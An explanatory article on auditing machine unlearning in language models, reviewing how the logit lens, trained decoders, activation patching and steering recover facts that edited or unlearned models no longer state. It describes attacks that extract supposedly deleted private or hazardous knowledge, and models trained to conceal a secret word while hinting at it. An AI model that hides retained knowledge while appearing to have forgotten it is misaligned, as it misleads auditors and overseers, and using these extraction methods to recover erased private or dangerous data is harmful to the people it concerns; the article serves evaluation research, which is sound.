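# Logit Lens and Neuron Ablation as Tests of Whether Unlearned Facts Remain in a Language Model

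## What does it mean for an unlearned fact to remain encoded?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data, while keeping its other abilities. For large language models, the data are usually private details, copyrighted text or dangerous technical knowledge. Privacy law adds some pressure to unlearn, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have data about them deleted, and a model that can recite someone's details may conflict with that right. Retraining the model without the data would solve the problem, but almost nobody can afford to retrain a current large language model for each request. Developers instead adjust the trained model, and someone then has to check whether the adjustment worked.

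Asking a model questions isn't enough to show that a fact is gone, because the model may still encode a fact it no longer states. Two ways to look inside the model with fairly little compute are the logit lens, which turns the state of a middle layer into a ranking of words, and neuron ablation, which switches off chosen neurons to show what depended on them. Both require some prior idea of what it means for a fact to be "in" a network, and explaining that requires a brief description of the network's parts.

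### From question to answer inside a transformer

A language model should continue the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used this example and traced about 1,200 similar prompts through each of two older open models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers).

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in those two models), and looks up a vector for each. This vector starts the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. If x is the vector that enters a layer, the vector that leaves it is x + a + m, where a comes from the layer's attention block and m from its feed-forward block, usually called the MLP. Attention carries information from earlier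 positions in the text to later ones, while the MLP works on each position separately.

An MLP consists of many hidden units, or neurons. Each has a vector of input weights k and an output vector v, and neither changes once training is over. Leaving out constants, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the block's output as a sum over its neurons:

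m = Σᵢ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the block's input and φ is a simple nonlinear function. The number φ(x · kᵢ) is the neuron's activation, which scales vᵢ without changing its direction. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed the interpretation that most later work builds on, in which kᵢ is a key that matches some pattern in the text and vᵢ is the value that the neuron outputs when the key matches. In an idealised example from *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026), one neuron responds to the two names together at the token "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan plays", and its output vector adds "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" to the stream. In real models such features rarely correspond to single neurons, but the arithmetic is the same.

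After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and "Apple" has the highest probability.

Between the lookup and that final step, Geva and colleagues found that different parts of the network handle roughly separate tasks. Early MLPs add attributes of Beats Music to the last token of its name. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the final position, and then attention heads in the upper layers bring the matching attribute there. When they blocked attention from the final position to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, in somewhat earlier layers, lowered it by 35% to 45%.

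A fact is probably not stored in a single place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can produce the attribute. Across 2,000 facts per model, the set averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial lookup. In roughly 80% of cases, they also found an alternative set of layers that worked. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that attention contributes more to factual recall than MLPs do in Qwen-based models. Both results complicate attempts to find a fact by inspecting MLP neurons.

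### What unlearning aims at

The forget set is the data whose influence unlearning should remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) states the usual aim, that the unlearned model should behave like a retain-only model, meaning one trained only on the retain set. The main families of methods try to approximate the retain-only model in different ways.

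- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, making its answers less likely. Zhang and colleagues show that the push does not weaken once an answer has become improbable, so the model soon slides into gibberish.
- Gradient difference does the same while also training normally on the retain set.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats forget-set answers as dispreferred responses, and its push fades as their probability drops below what it was in the original model.
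- "I don't know" training teaches the model to give a refusal in place of the answer.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) works on hidden states. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes it, training pushes the states that forget data produce towards random vectors and holds the states for retain data near their old values.
- Direct weight edits locate the parameters behind a particular fact and overwrite them. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, class editing as a neighbouring field, since an editor has a replacement fact in mind and an unlearner need not.

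For a real language model, the retain-only reference is mostly a thought experiment. Qiu and colleagues call full retraining generally infeasible, and outside auditors cannot access the training data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gets around this with a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers written by GPT-4. Because the authors are invented, no model's pretraining data includes them. The original model is a pretrained model fine-tuned on all 200. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model without the 2, 10 or 20 authors in the forget set gives a true retain-only model for very little money. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the field's de facto testbed.

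An unlearned model has to be compared with a retain-only model because a model that never learned the facts can still score above zero. Llama-2-7B scored 0.98 after fine-tuning on a measure of word overlap with the right answers, but it scored 0.36 even before fine-tuning, presumably because the answers repeat much of the questions' wording. For each forget-set question, Maini and colleagues compute the probability that the unlearned and retain-only models assign to false answers relative to a paraphrase of the true one. They then compare the two models' distributions with a statistical test, where a high p-value means the test could not distinguish the models. All four unlearning methods they tried, including gradient ascent, gradient difference and "I don't know" training, had p-values below 0.05 on the smallest forget set.

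TOFU does have a limitation, which is that the model learns the facts in five passes of fine-tuning and may well encode them differently from facts it learned from thousands of web pages.

### Passing the output tests by changing one layer

TOFU's test, like most others, measures only the model's outputs. A result on image classifiers shows that this can be badly misleading. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, then set out to make it forget one class. They froze everything except the final linear layer, which they trained to copy the original network's outputs with the forgotten class's score set to minus infinity.

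This took six seconds, while retraining from scratch took two and a half hours. The modified network got every image of the forgotten class wrong, as intended, and kept 95.2% accuracy on test images, compared with 95.6% for the retrained network. Jeon and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack, which guesses from the outputs whether an example was in the training data. The modified network's result was closer to the retrained network's than that of any of five published unlearning methods, and it ranked second in a direct comparison of output distributions. Yet every layer before the last was identical to the original's, so those layers still computed whatever they had computed before about the forgotten class.

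Other methods had the same problem, though less obviously. Jeon and colleagues discarded the final layer of each network, froze the rest, and trained a new final layer on a random 2% of the training data. Networks from three of the unlearning methods then recognised the supposedly forgotten class more than 82% of the time, compared with at most 41% for the retrained network.

To put a number on what stays behind, they defined the information difference index. It rests on mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells about another; here the variables are a layer's features and whether an image belongs to the forget set. With I standing for that quantity summed over layers, the index is

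(I of the unlearned model − I of the retrained model) / (I of the original − I of the retrained model)

A score of 0 means the network matches a retrained one, and a score of 1 means it has lost none of the information. The network with only its last layer changed scores exactly 1.0 by definition, because its other layers were not changed. The result for a method called CF-5 on the larger ImageNet dataset is more informative. CF-5 came within a point of the retrained network on the membership attack but still scored 0.70.

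### Suppression and erasure

An unlearned fact is suppressed if it remains in the network but its expression is blocked, and erased if nothing remains from which anyone could recover it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds an intermediate level for knowledge that is weaker but not gone. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tried to restore forgotten information from the features of middle layers and concluded that most approximate unlearning methods only suppress it.

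Does the image result carry over to language models? Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that it can. Suppose that moving the last hidden state in some direction v raises every logit by the same amount. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the output probabilities do not change at all, however far the state moves. A fact that shows up as a position along v is then plainly there in the hidden state and invisible in the output. Let ε measure how far the unembedding matrix departs from this ideal, and let μ be the average position along v for a given fact. Under the theorem's assumptions, which include Gaussian noise of variance τ² along v, the information that the output carries about the fact is at most

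ε² Var(μ)

while the information in the hidden state is at least

½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

where N(μ), the entropy power, measures how widely μ spreads from fact to fact. The second expression does not contain ε. Push ε to zero and the output leaks nothing, yet the hidden state can hold as much as one likes.

This shows that a fact can be suppressed without being erased, but not whether any actual unlearning method works that way. To investigate this, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained small decoders on the hidden states of unlearned models, using 80% of the forget set, and tested them on the remaining 20%. One test question is about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A Llama-2-7B model unlearned with NPO outputs 2004, while a decoder attached to layer 28, three layers below the top, outputs the correct year, 2005.

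This example is not conclusive, because John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, and a model that had never seen the news article might also give that year. The results across TOFU and two other benchmarks are stronger evidence. Decoders applied to hidden states generally recovered more of the forget set than the models' outputs revealed.

### Four senses of "still encoded"

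The stag party example also shows why we need to distinguish several senses of "encoded". At layer 28 the year was *readable*, meaning some decoder could extract it, but the model's own answer gave no sign that the year was *used*. Two other senses describe the network when it isn't processing a prompt. A fact may be *stored* in the weights, and it may be *recoverable* by further training.

Whether a fact can be read from hidden states always depends on the decoder. On questions about dangerous biology, models unlearned with RMU appear to have lost the knowledge when tested with linear probes (simple classifiers on the hidden states), but the free-form decoders of Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered a good deal of information from the same kind of model. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) use the original model as the decoder. They copy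 hidden states from the unlearned model into the original, layer by layer, and record how far the probability of the right answer falls. If it falls as far as it does with states from a retain-only model, the knowledge at that layer has gone. If it hardly falls, the original's upper layers can still use the states they receive. Testing whether the unlearned model's own upper layers do so requires intervening in that model, as ablation does.

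A fact can also be stored in the weights without being readable from hidden states. Beckmann distinguishes associations stored in the weights from features active in a particular run, and notes that the link from Michael Jordan to basketball exists whether or not the model is processing anything about Jordan. If unlearning changed only the input weights of the neuron in that example, so that Jordan's name no longer activated it, the neuron's output vector would still point to basketball. But no hidden state would contain the fact when someone asked about Jordan, so a decoder could not read it. The backup routes that Hochman and colleagues found raise a similar question, because it is unclear whether models ever use them in an undisturbed run.

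Recoverability is the loosest of the four, because any working network can learn a fact if the training data contain it. Jeon and colleagues' retrained network had never seen any images of the forgotten class, yet it scored as much as 41% after a new final layer was trained on a little data. That score reflects general visual ability, not information left over from the forget set. In language models, the corresponding test is relearning, in which an unlearned model is briefly trained further. This test also needs a retain-only model for comparison, to show how quickly a network learns the fact from scratch.

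## How does the logit lens read a fact from a middle layer?

The logit lens applies the model's own decoder, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, to the residual stream of an earlier layer. It needs no fitting, whereas a decoder fitted to part of the forget set, like those of Reisizadeh and colleagues, might learn some of the answers itself.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 post about GPT-2. Nostalgebraist found that the word distributions decoded from successive layers converge fairly steadily on the model's final answer, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023).

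### Skipping the remaining layers

Let h_l be the residual-stream vector at some token position after layer l. The lens computes

logits at layer l = W_U · Norm(h_l)

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and Norm is the final normalisation, and softmax follows as usual. At the last layer, this is exactly how the model computes its own output.

At earlier layers the formula leaves something out, and Belrose and colleagues show what. If u_j is the update that layer j adds to the stream and the model has L layers, its real output is

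W_U · Norm(h_l + u_{l+1} + … + u_L)

The logit lens sets all of those updates to zero, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped after layer l. This simple formula revealed little in the GPT-Neo family of models, so in 2021 nostalgebraist also tried a variant that keeps the last layer and skips only the layers between l and the last. Belrose and colleagues found the variant only partly successful.

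The logit lens can give sensible readings at a middle layer because each layer only adds to the stream. A layer that adds nothing passes the vector on intact, and nothing in particular pushes the model to keep changing coordinates. Many developers also train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours many small changes over one big one. A prediction can therefore build up gradually, in the same coordinates that the unembedding matrix reads. In the Beats Music example, the upper attention heads bring the company's owner to the final position, so "Apple" could start to show up in the lens from about those layers on. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, however. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotations at the end, which would leave its answers unchanged and turn the lens readings into noise.

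The logit lens assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the final layer. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measure, Don't Optimize* that unlearning itself may break this assumption. Two later variants, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, apply a correction for each layer before decoding.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words and a residual stream of two numbers, leaving normalisation aside for now. The rows of its unembedding matrix are Paris (2, 0), Rome (0, 2) and "unknown" (1, −1). A word's logit is the dot product of its row with the residual stream state.

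Someone asks a model which city the Eiffel Tower is in. After a middle layer, the state at the final position is (1.5, 0.2). The later layers together add (−1.3, −1.7), so the final state is (0.2, −1.5).

| Word | Middle logit | Middle probability | Change from later layers | Final logit | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3.0 | 0.80 | −2.6 | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| Rome | 0.4 | 0.06 | −3.4 | −3.0 | 0.01 |
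| "unknown" | 1.3 | 0.15 | +0.4 | 1.7 | 0.78 |

The model answers "unknown", although the lens gave Paris a probability of 0.80 at a middle layer. The later layers barely raise the logit of "unknown", but they lower the logits of both cities enough to make it the top answer.

Without normalisation, doubling the middle state in the example to (3, 0.4) keeps the words in the same order but raises the probability of Paris from 0.80 to 0.96. States in real models can differ a lot in length from layer to layer. The final normalisation brings them to a standard scale, so that a longer vector doesn't look like a more confident prediction.

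### Which state to read

A model has a state for every layer and every token, so the auditor has to choose which ones to read. The model uses the state at each position to predict the next token, so the obvious place to look is the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

An auditor who applies the lens only at the last token of a prompt could miss an answer that appears at an earlier one. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral chat models to reply "forgot" whenever the prompt marks the correct answer as something to forget. One prompt marks "Paris" and then asks where the Eiffel Tower is. It ends with a tag that closes the user's turn, and the model receives this tag as several tokens. The lens gives "Paris" at one of the tag's earlier tokens. At the last token, a closing bracket, "forgot" is the top prediction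 in the final layer.

The word "Paris" is in the prompt, so the model might simply be carrying it forward. But Takashiro and colleagues also ran the question with "Japan" marked instead. "Paris" still appeared at the same piece of the tag, even though the model could not have copied it from this prompt.

Sometimes it isn't obvious which token position to read. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 versions of the open model Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The lens often gave the secret word its highest probability at short tokens such as "a" or "the". The researchers therefore averaged each candidate's probability over every position in the response and excluded any word the model had written, since the secret could not be among those.

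The prompt matters too, because the lens can only read what the model computes in a particular run. A follow-up paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), points out that a model asked directly for its secret can refuse without retrieving it. With direct questions, the secret was present in the hidden states for only a fraction of responses. Something similar could happen in an unlearned model that has learned to reply "I don't know" as soon as it recognises an author's name, so it makes sense to include questions that need the fact without asking for it outright.

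An auditor can also decode the output of a single attention or MLP block instead of the whole residual stream. Apart from normalisation, the decoding is linear, so the logits of the stream are the sum of the logits of everything the blocks have added to it. The "change from later layers" column in the table shows what those layers contributed, while the whole stream shows the running total. If there is time for only one, the whole stream is probably the better choice. Lee and colleagues compared copying states from a retain-only model into the original at four places in the layer. Replacing the full layer output lowered the probability of the right answer most at every layer, and the gap widened in later layers.

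The standard formula takes its decoder, the normalisation and unembedding matrix, from the model under test. Lee and colleagues, who include the logit lens as a comparison for their own patching test, instead pass the unlearned model's states through the original model's decoder. The choice matters when unlearning has altered the decoder itself. In the image network that "forgot" a class through a change to its last layer alone, decoding with the original last layer would still recover the class, but decoding with the changed one would not.

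### How to score the reading

Each reading is a list of tens of thousands of probabilities, and the result of an audit depends heavily on how the auditor turns that list into a number.

The simplest score is the probability of the correct answer. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) used it in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* after making Llama 3.1 8B unlearn high-school chemistry questions in several languages. The probability of the correct answer in English fell from about 29% to 1.5% at middle layers, and they concluded that the knowledge was gone from the model's internal representations.

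An auditor might reasonably be wary of both numbers. Before unlearning, the model got 86% of the English questions right, so a reading of 29% is compatible with knowing the material well. The questions have four options, so a model that had never studied chemistry could still put about 25% on the right one by guessing. A reading far below that may mean that training disrupted how the model answers multiple-choice questions, whether or not it removed the chemistry knowledge.

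Rank is less sensitive to how confident the model is overall. A common version asks whether the answer is among the k most probable tokens. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, give a practical reason for accepting a short list. Someone guessing a password gets several attempts, and a person whose phone number appears among ten candidates has not got much privacy. They pool the top k tokens from each of a chosen set of layers, which gives a budget of

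B = k × number of layers

so the top four tokens from five layers make up to 20 candidates. In their illustration, the deleted answer "Spain" enters the top tokens in the middle layers and has vanished by the last one.

Patil and colleagues also rank tokens by how much their probability changes between neighbouring layers, reasoning that a suppressed answer's probability has to rise before it falls. If we treat the middle and final states in the worked example as neighbours, Paris has the largest fall, from 0.80 to 0.21. Patil and colleagues tuned k and the choice of layers to maximise their attacks' success rate. That is reasonable for estimating what a well-prepared attacker could extract, but an auditor who picks a layer without tuning should expect to find less.

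Results for the Taboo models depend heavily on the scoring rule. Cywiński and colleagues read every model at layer 32, chosen because the secret word often appeared there, and used ten prompts per model.

| What counts as success | Top guess only | Top five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word found in at least one of ten responses | 35% | 75% |
| Secret word found, counting each response separately | 16.5% | 35% |
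| Secret word is the most frequent guess over ten responses | 25% | 20% |

The models and the layer are the same throughout, yet the success rate ranges from 16.5% to 75%. These rates may also overstate how well the lens works. In the follow-up, Cywiński and colleagues report that an earlier version of their training had no unrelated conversations mixed in, which biased the models' activations towards the secret and made methods like the lens unrealistically effective. They fixed this by adding ten times as much ordinary chat data.

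An auditor can also use a forced choice between two answers, which can give a very different result from the full distribution. In the worked example, if only Paris and Rome are compared, Paris gets 0.93 at the middle layer and 0.97 at the end. By this measure, the preference for Paris grows even though the model stops giving it as the answer. This is useful if the auditor suspects that the model has learned to prefer a refusal over every real answer. But a forced choice always produces a winner, even when both answers have very low probability in the full distribution.

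The auditor must also decide how to combine layers. Song and colleagues use a generous rule with their Jacobian lens. A question counts as a hit if any token linked to the forgotten author ranks in the top ten at any position they read, in any layer of a band from the middle of the network upwards. They chose the band using authors set aside for that purpose. They count only questions where the model doesn't give the answer openly, since an ordinary output test would catch the rest.

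Takashiro and colleagues instead count the layers in which the answer is the most probable token. A 32-layer model could therefore score from 0 to 32, and an answer that ranked second in every layer would score 0. One of their fine-tuned Llama 2 7B models averaged 0.14 on questions about world facts and 0.03 on questions about real authors, which is very low for a model that, in their view, only pretends to forget.

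A looser rule finds more hidden facts but also produces more accidental hits, which is one more reason to compare with a retain-only model. The version of the logit lens in Lee and colleagues has this built in. For each layer, they take the average log-probability of the answer's tokens in three models and compute

erasure = (original − unlearned) / (original − retain-only)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. In one example, the retain-only model's value at the final layer was 1.713 below the original's and the unlearned model's was 0.436 below, so unlearning had covered about a quarter of the distance (0.436 / 1.713 ≈ 0.25). The overall score is a weighted average over layers, in which a layer counts for more if the original and retain-only models differ more there. Layers with a difference of 0.05 or less don't count at all. The calculation is cheap, and took 26 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter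 Llama model on one graphics card.

### Answers longer than one token

The method described so far works best when the answer is a single token. Patil and colleagues tested only such answers, for simplicity, but most names, dates and book titles are longer. For example, one of TOFU's fictitious authors is called Hsiao Yun-Hwa, and no single position in the model predicts the whole name.

To handle this, Lee and colleagues first split each TOFU answer into an introductory part, such as "The author's full name is", and the part that states the fact. They then feed the model the question and the complete answer in one pass, and read the lens at the position just before each token of the name. Each token's probability is therefore conditioned on the correct tokens before it. The score is the average log-probability.

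This means the auditor doesn't need to generate text, and an early mistake can't affect the rest of the answer. However, the correct tokens can make later ones easy to guess. Given most of a name, even a model that was never trained on text about the author may predict the last piece. The first token usually tests recall more directly, although it may be a common word or a fragment that many names share. Comparing with a retain-only model helps here as well, because that model is given the same correct tokens.

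### What a positive reading means

A positive reading means only that the decoder favours a particular token when applied to the state at a given layer and position. The fact is then readable there, in the sense used earlier. But if a middle layer of an unlearned model ranks first an answer that the model never gives, and a retain-only model shows nothing similar, then the answer's absence from the unlearned model's output is poor evidence of erasure.

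The reading does not show that later layers use the information. Imagine two models that have the middle state (1.5, 0.2) and end up at "unknown". In one, the later layers detect the part of the state that points to Paris and cancel it. In the other, they respond only to the words "Eiffel Tower" in the prompt, and would add the same (−1.3, −1.7) whatever the middle state contained. The lens gives identical readings for both models, at the middle layer and at the end. Telling them apart requires changing the middle state and checking whether what the later layers add also changes.

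## What has the logit lens found in models after unlearning?

Patil and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests in 2023, before NPO and RMU existed. They deleted facts from GPT-J by editing its weights, used the logit lens to read 20 candidate answers from its middle layers, and counted how often the deleted answer was among them. To their knowledge, they were the first to use the lens to extract facts deliberately removed from a model.

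### Deleted facts in GPT-J

The facts came from CounterFact, a set of factual sentences to complete, and zsRE, a set of short questions based on Wikipedia. GPT-J got only 34% of the single-token CounterFact answers right, and 25% of those in zsRE. Deleting a fact that the model doesn't know makes no sense, so Patil and colleagues sampled 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE that it did know.

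Patil and colleagues deleted each fact separately, using two weight editors. ROME rewrites an MLP matrix in a single layer, by default layer 6 of GPT-J's 28, while MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, here 5 to 7. Both editors need a new answer to replace the old one, and they mostly used the word "dummy", which worked better than "I don't know". With ROME on CounterFact, the edits achieved 99.6% of the possible rise in the probability of "dummy". Accuracy on randomly chosen other facts changed by about half a percentage point. These edits would probably have passed an ordinary output test.

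But the deleted answer was among the 20 candidates for 38% of the CounterFact facts after ROME edits, and for 89% of the zsRE facts after MEMIT edits. Both methods change layers in roughly the first quarter of the network, so an answer that appears in the middle layers probably got there despite the edit.

Some of these hits may be luck. If the answer is a country, a list of 20 likely words could include the right one even if the model had lost the fact. Patil and colleagues had no retain-only model for measuring how often that happens. But when they allowed only one candidate, they recovered 18% of the answers from the ROME-edited CounterFact models, which is harder to explain by chance.

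Patil and colleagues suggest that MEMIT's rate may be higher because spreading an edit over several layers leaves the model more vulnerable, but they acknowledge that MEMIT may simply have made weaker edits. Its edits achieved only 91% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability on zsRE and 88% on CounterFact.

### Editing the lens readings themselves

If the middle layers give the answer away, an obvious remedy is to edit them too. Patil and colleagues tried this with an objective based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For the lens distribution at layer l, which gives token y the probability p_l(y), the entropy is

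H_l = −Σ p_l(y) log p_l(y)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is largest when every token is equally likely. The new objective maximised the average of H_l over a set of layers, so that the lens would show no favourite at any of them.

To check the result without the lens, they also ran an attack that uses only the model's replies. A second model rewords the original prompt several times, and the attacker samples 20 replies to the reworded versions. The table shows the share of deleted facts each approach recovered. For the lens, it uses whichever of the two scoring rules did better.

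| Editor and dataset | "Dummy" edit: lens | "Dummy" edit: rewording | Entropy edit: lens | Entropy edit: rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | 37.7% | 29.0% | 2.4% | 27.9% |
| ROME, zsRE | 59.1% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 18.5% |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 72.6% | 49.3% | 39.0% | 50.8% |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 88.6% | 29.3% | 39.9% | 29.7% |

With ROME on CounterFact, the share of facts recovered with the logit lens fell from 37.7% to 2.4%, but rewording the prompt still recovered 27.9%, almost as many as before. An auditor who used only the lens would have concluded that nearly all the facts were gone. The edit probably flattened the lens readings for one wording of each prompt, and other wordings lead to other hidden states.

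The remedy also disturbed closely related facts more than the "dummy" edit did, changing accuracy on them by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 3.8. It was much less effective with MEMIT, where the lens still recovered about 40% of the answers.

A narrower objective only required the deleted answer to rank below the top k tokens, by some margin, at each chosen layer. For ROME on CounterFact, this cut the success rate of the attack that collects top tokens to 4.4%, but the attack that looks for sharp rises and falls between layers still succeeded 20.3% of the time. So an edit designed against one way of scoring the lens output can leave the answer recoverable with another.

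### The effect of changing different layers

In a multilingual study published in February 2026, Li and colleagues examined which layer to change. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on school chemistry, history and law questions in seven languages, then used RMU to make it forget the chemistry. RMU normally updates three neighbouring layers, but they restricted each run to one. They ran RMU only on the English, Spanish and Portuguese versions, to see whether forgetting carried over to German, French, Hindi and Italian.

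The lens score is the average probability that the decoder assigns to the correct answer. The table shows it next to ordinary accuracy for two groups of questions: chemistry in English, which the model should forget, and history and law in Hindi, which it should keep.

| Model | Chemistry, English: accuracy | Chemistry, English: lens | History and law, Hindi: accuracy | History and law, Hindi: lens |
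|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12% | 23.0% | 0% | 25.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 86% | 29.4% | 23% | 30.1% |
| RMU at layer 2 | 2% | 1.4% | 0% | 3.5% |
| RMU at layer 9 | 2% | 1.5% | 20% | 29.6% |
| RMU at layer 16 | 0% | 2.4% | 24% | 29.8% |
| RMU at layer 30 | 86% | 29.4% | 23% | 30.0% |

Layers 9 and 16 gave the best results. Chemistry accuracy fell almost to zero in all seven languages, while the model kept most of its history and law knowledge. Changing layer 2 also removed the chemistry knowledge but badly damaged unrelated knowledge in the languages left out of training. In German, accuracy on history and law fell from 58% to 1%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the early layers' role in basic language processing, where damage affects all later processing.

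Changing layer 30 failed to remove the chemistry knowledge. The model still answered 86% of the English chemistry questions correctly, and the lens reading stayed at 29.4%. Because the knowledge still showed in the model's answers, the lens reading isn't a sign of hidden knowledge, and any output test would have detected the failure.

Why it failed is less clear. Li and colleagues argue that the model has already retrieved the knowledge before layer 30. This explains why a change at layer 30 can't erase it, but not why the model could still give the answers, since everything it outputs has to pass through layer 30, and scrambling the states there would have ruined the answers too. No lens reading in any of the seven languages moved by more than 0.03 percentage points, which suggests that training hardly changed the model. Li and colleagues also tried other learning rates, training lengths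 and penalty strengths, but none helped.

The low readings at layers 9 and 16 are harder to interpret, because a model can produce a reading of about 25% on four-option questions without knowing the subject. In the first row of the table, for example, the model got none of the Hindi history and law questions right before fine-tuning, yet the lens put 25.1% on the correct answer.

For English chemistry, fine-tuning raised the reading by only 6.4 points, from 23.0% to 29.4%. RMU at layer 9 then lowered it by 27.9 points. If we treat the model before fine-tuning as a rough stand-in for one that never learned the questions, unlearning lowered the reading by more than four times as much as it needed to (27.9 / 6.4 ≈ 4.4).

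An overshoot of that size suggests that RMU disrupted how the model handles multiple-choice questions. The probabilities of the three wrong options would help settle this. If they collapsed too, the low reading reflects that disruption and is little evidence of whether the model still knows the chemistry.

Li and colleagues describe these figures as readings from intermediate layers and name layer 9 and the final layer as their checkpoints, but they don't give the layer for each result. At least the reading that fell after the change at layer 16 must come from that layer or later, because a change there can't affect what the model computes at earlier layers such as layer 9.

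### Late changes, measured without the lens

Another multilingual study reaches a conclusion that sounds like a lens finding, though it didn't use the lens. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on TOFU's 200 fictitious authors, then trained the models to forget two of those authors. Their main method, direct preference optimisation, teaches the model to prefer replies such as "I'm not sure" over the true answer.

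After Qwen learned and then unlearned the authors in English, its score on English questions about the forgotten authors fell from 93 to about 3 out of 100. To find out where in the network this happened, Xiang and colleagues compared hidden states in the models before and after unlearning. They took the state at the last token of each question and computed the cosine similarity between the two versions,

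cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity stayed very high through about the first two-thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger dip for Chinese, and then dropped sharply. Xiang and colleagues infer that unlearning mostly changes how the model turns knowledge into words and leaves the knowledge itself largely intact.

However, high similarity is weak evidence for this, and Xiang and colleagues caution that it doesn't directly measure whether the model retrieves a fact. Hidden states in a language model tend to share a few very large components, and the researchers found high similarity even between unrelated questions. If a state has 100 units along a direction common to all prompts and 1 unit along a direction that carries an author's birthplace, removing the birthplace completely would lower the similarity only from 1 to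 0.99995.

A late drop in similarity also doesn't mean that unlearning changed the late layers most. Xiang and colleagues updated all of the model's weights, and each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so small differences from many layers could accumulate and become obvious only near the end. In another analysis, they projected the states onto the two main directions of variation, and the two models' Chinese states were already separate by layer 10.

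Their steering experiment gives better evidence that the facts survived. They trained a second model to forget a different set of authors, and measured how its hidden states on questions about those authors differed from the states of the model before unlearning. The average difference, scaled to length 1, is a vector g for each layer. While the original unlearned model was answering questions about the two forgotten authors, they changed its state h at several neighbouring layers to

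h − α |h| g

where α sets the strength of the push. This recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma. Since g came from questions about other authors, it presumably couldn't have supplied the answers, which must have come from the model itself. A vector computed only from English questions also brought back answers in the other four languages, and the approach worked after gradient ascent and NPO as well.

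These recovery rates are upper estimates, because Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength of the push on the forgotten questions themselves. Random vectors also recovered some answers, though far fewer. Even so, the result makes it plausible that the lens would find the answers in these models. If it didn't, the reason might be the limits of the lens rather than the absence of the facts.

### Low readings throughout the network

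Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report the opposite of what the early GPT-J experiments showed. Their unlearning method, FALCON, works on hidden states, as RMU does. It first finds the layer where the states for forget data and retain data have the least mutual information, because a change there should do the least collateral damage. It then trains the forget states away from their old values and towards new vectors, chosen to avoid the main directions in which the old states varied.

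Hu and colleagues tested it on WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity. On the open model Yi-6B-Chat, accuracy fell from 65.4% to 27.7% in biology and from 42.6% to 25.3% in cybersecurity. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

They then applied the lens to the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. The scores stayed close to the unlearned model's ordinary score and far below the original model's. An attack that optimises a string to put before each question did no better, reaching 28.9% accuracy for biology and 24.7% for cybersecurity after 2,000 rounds.

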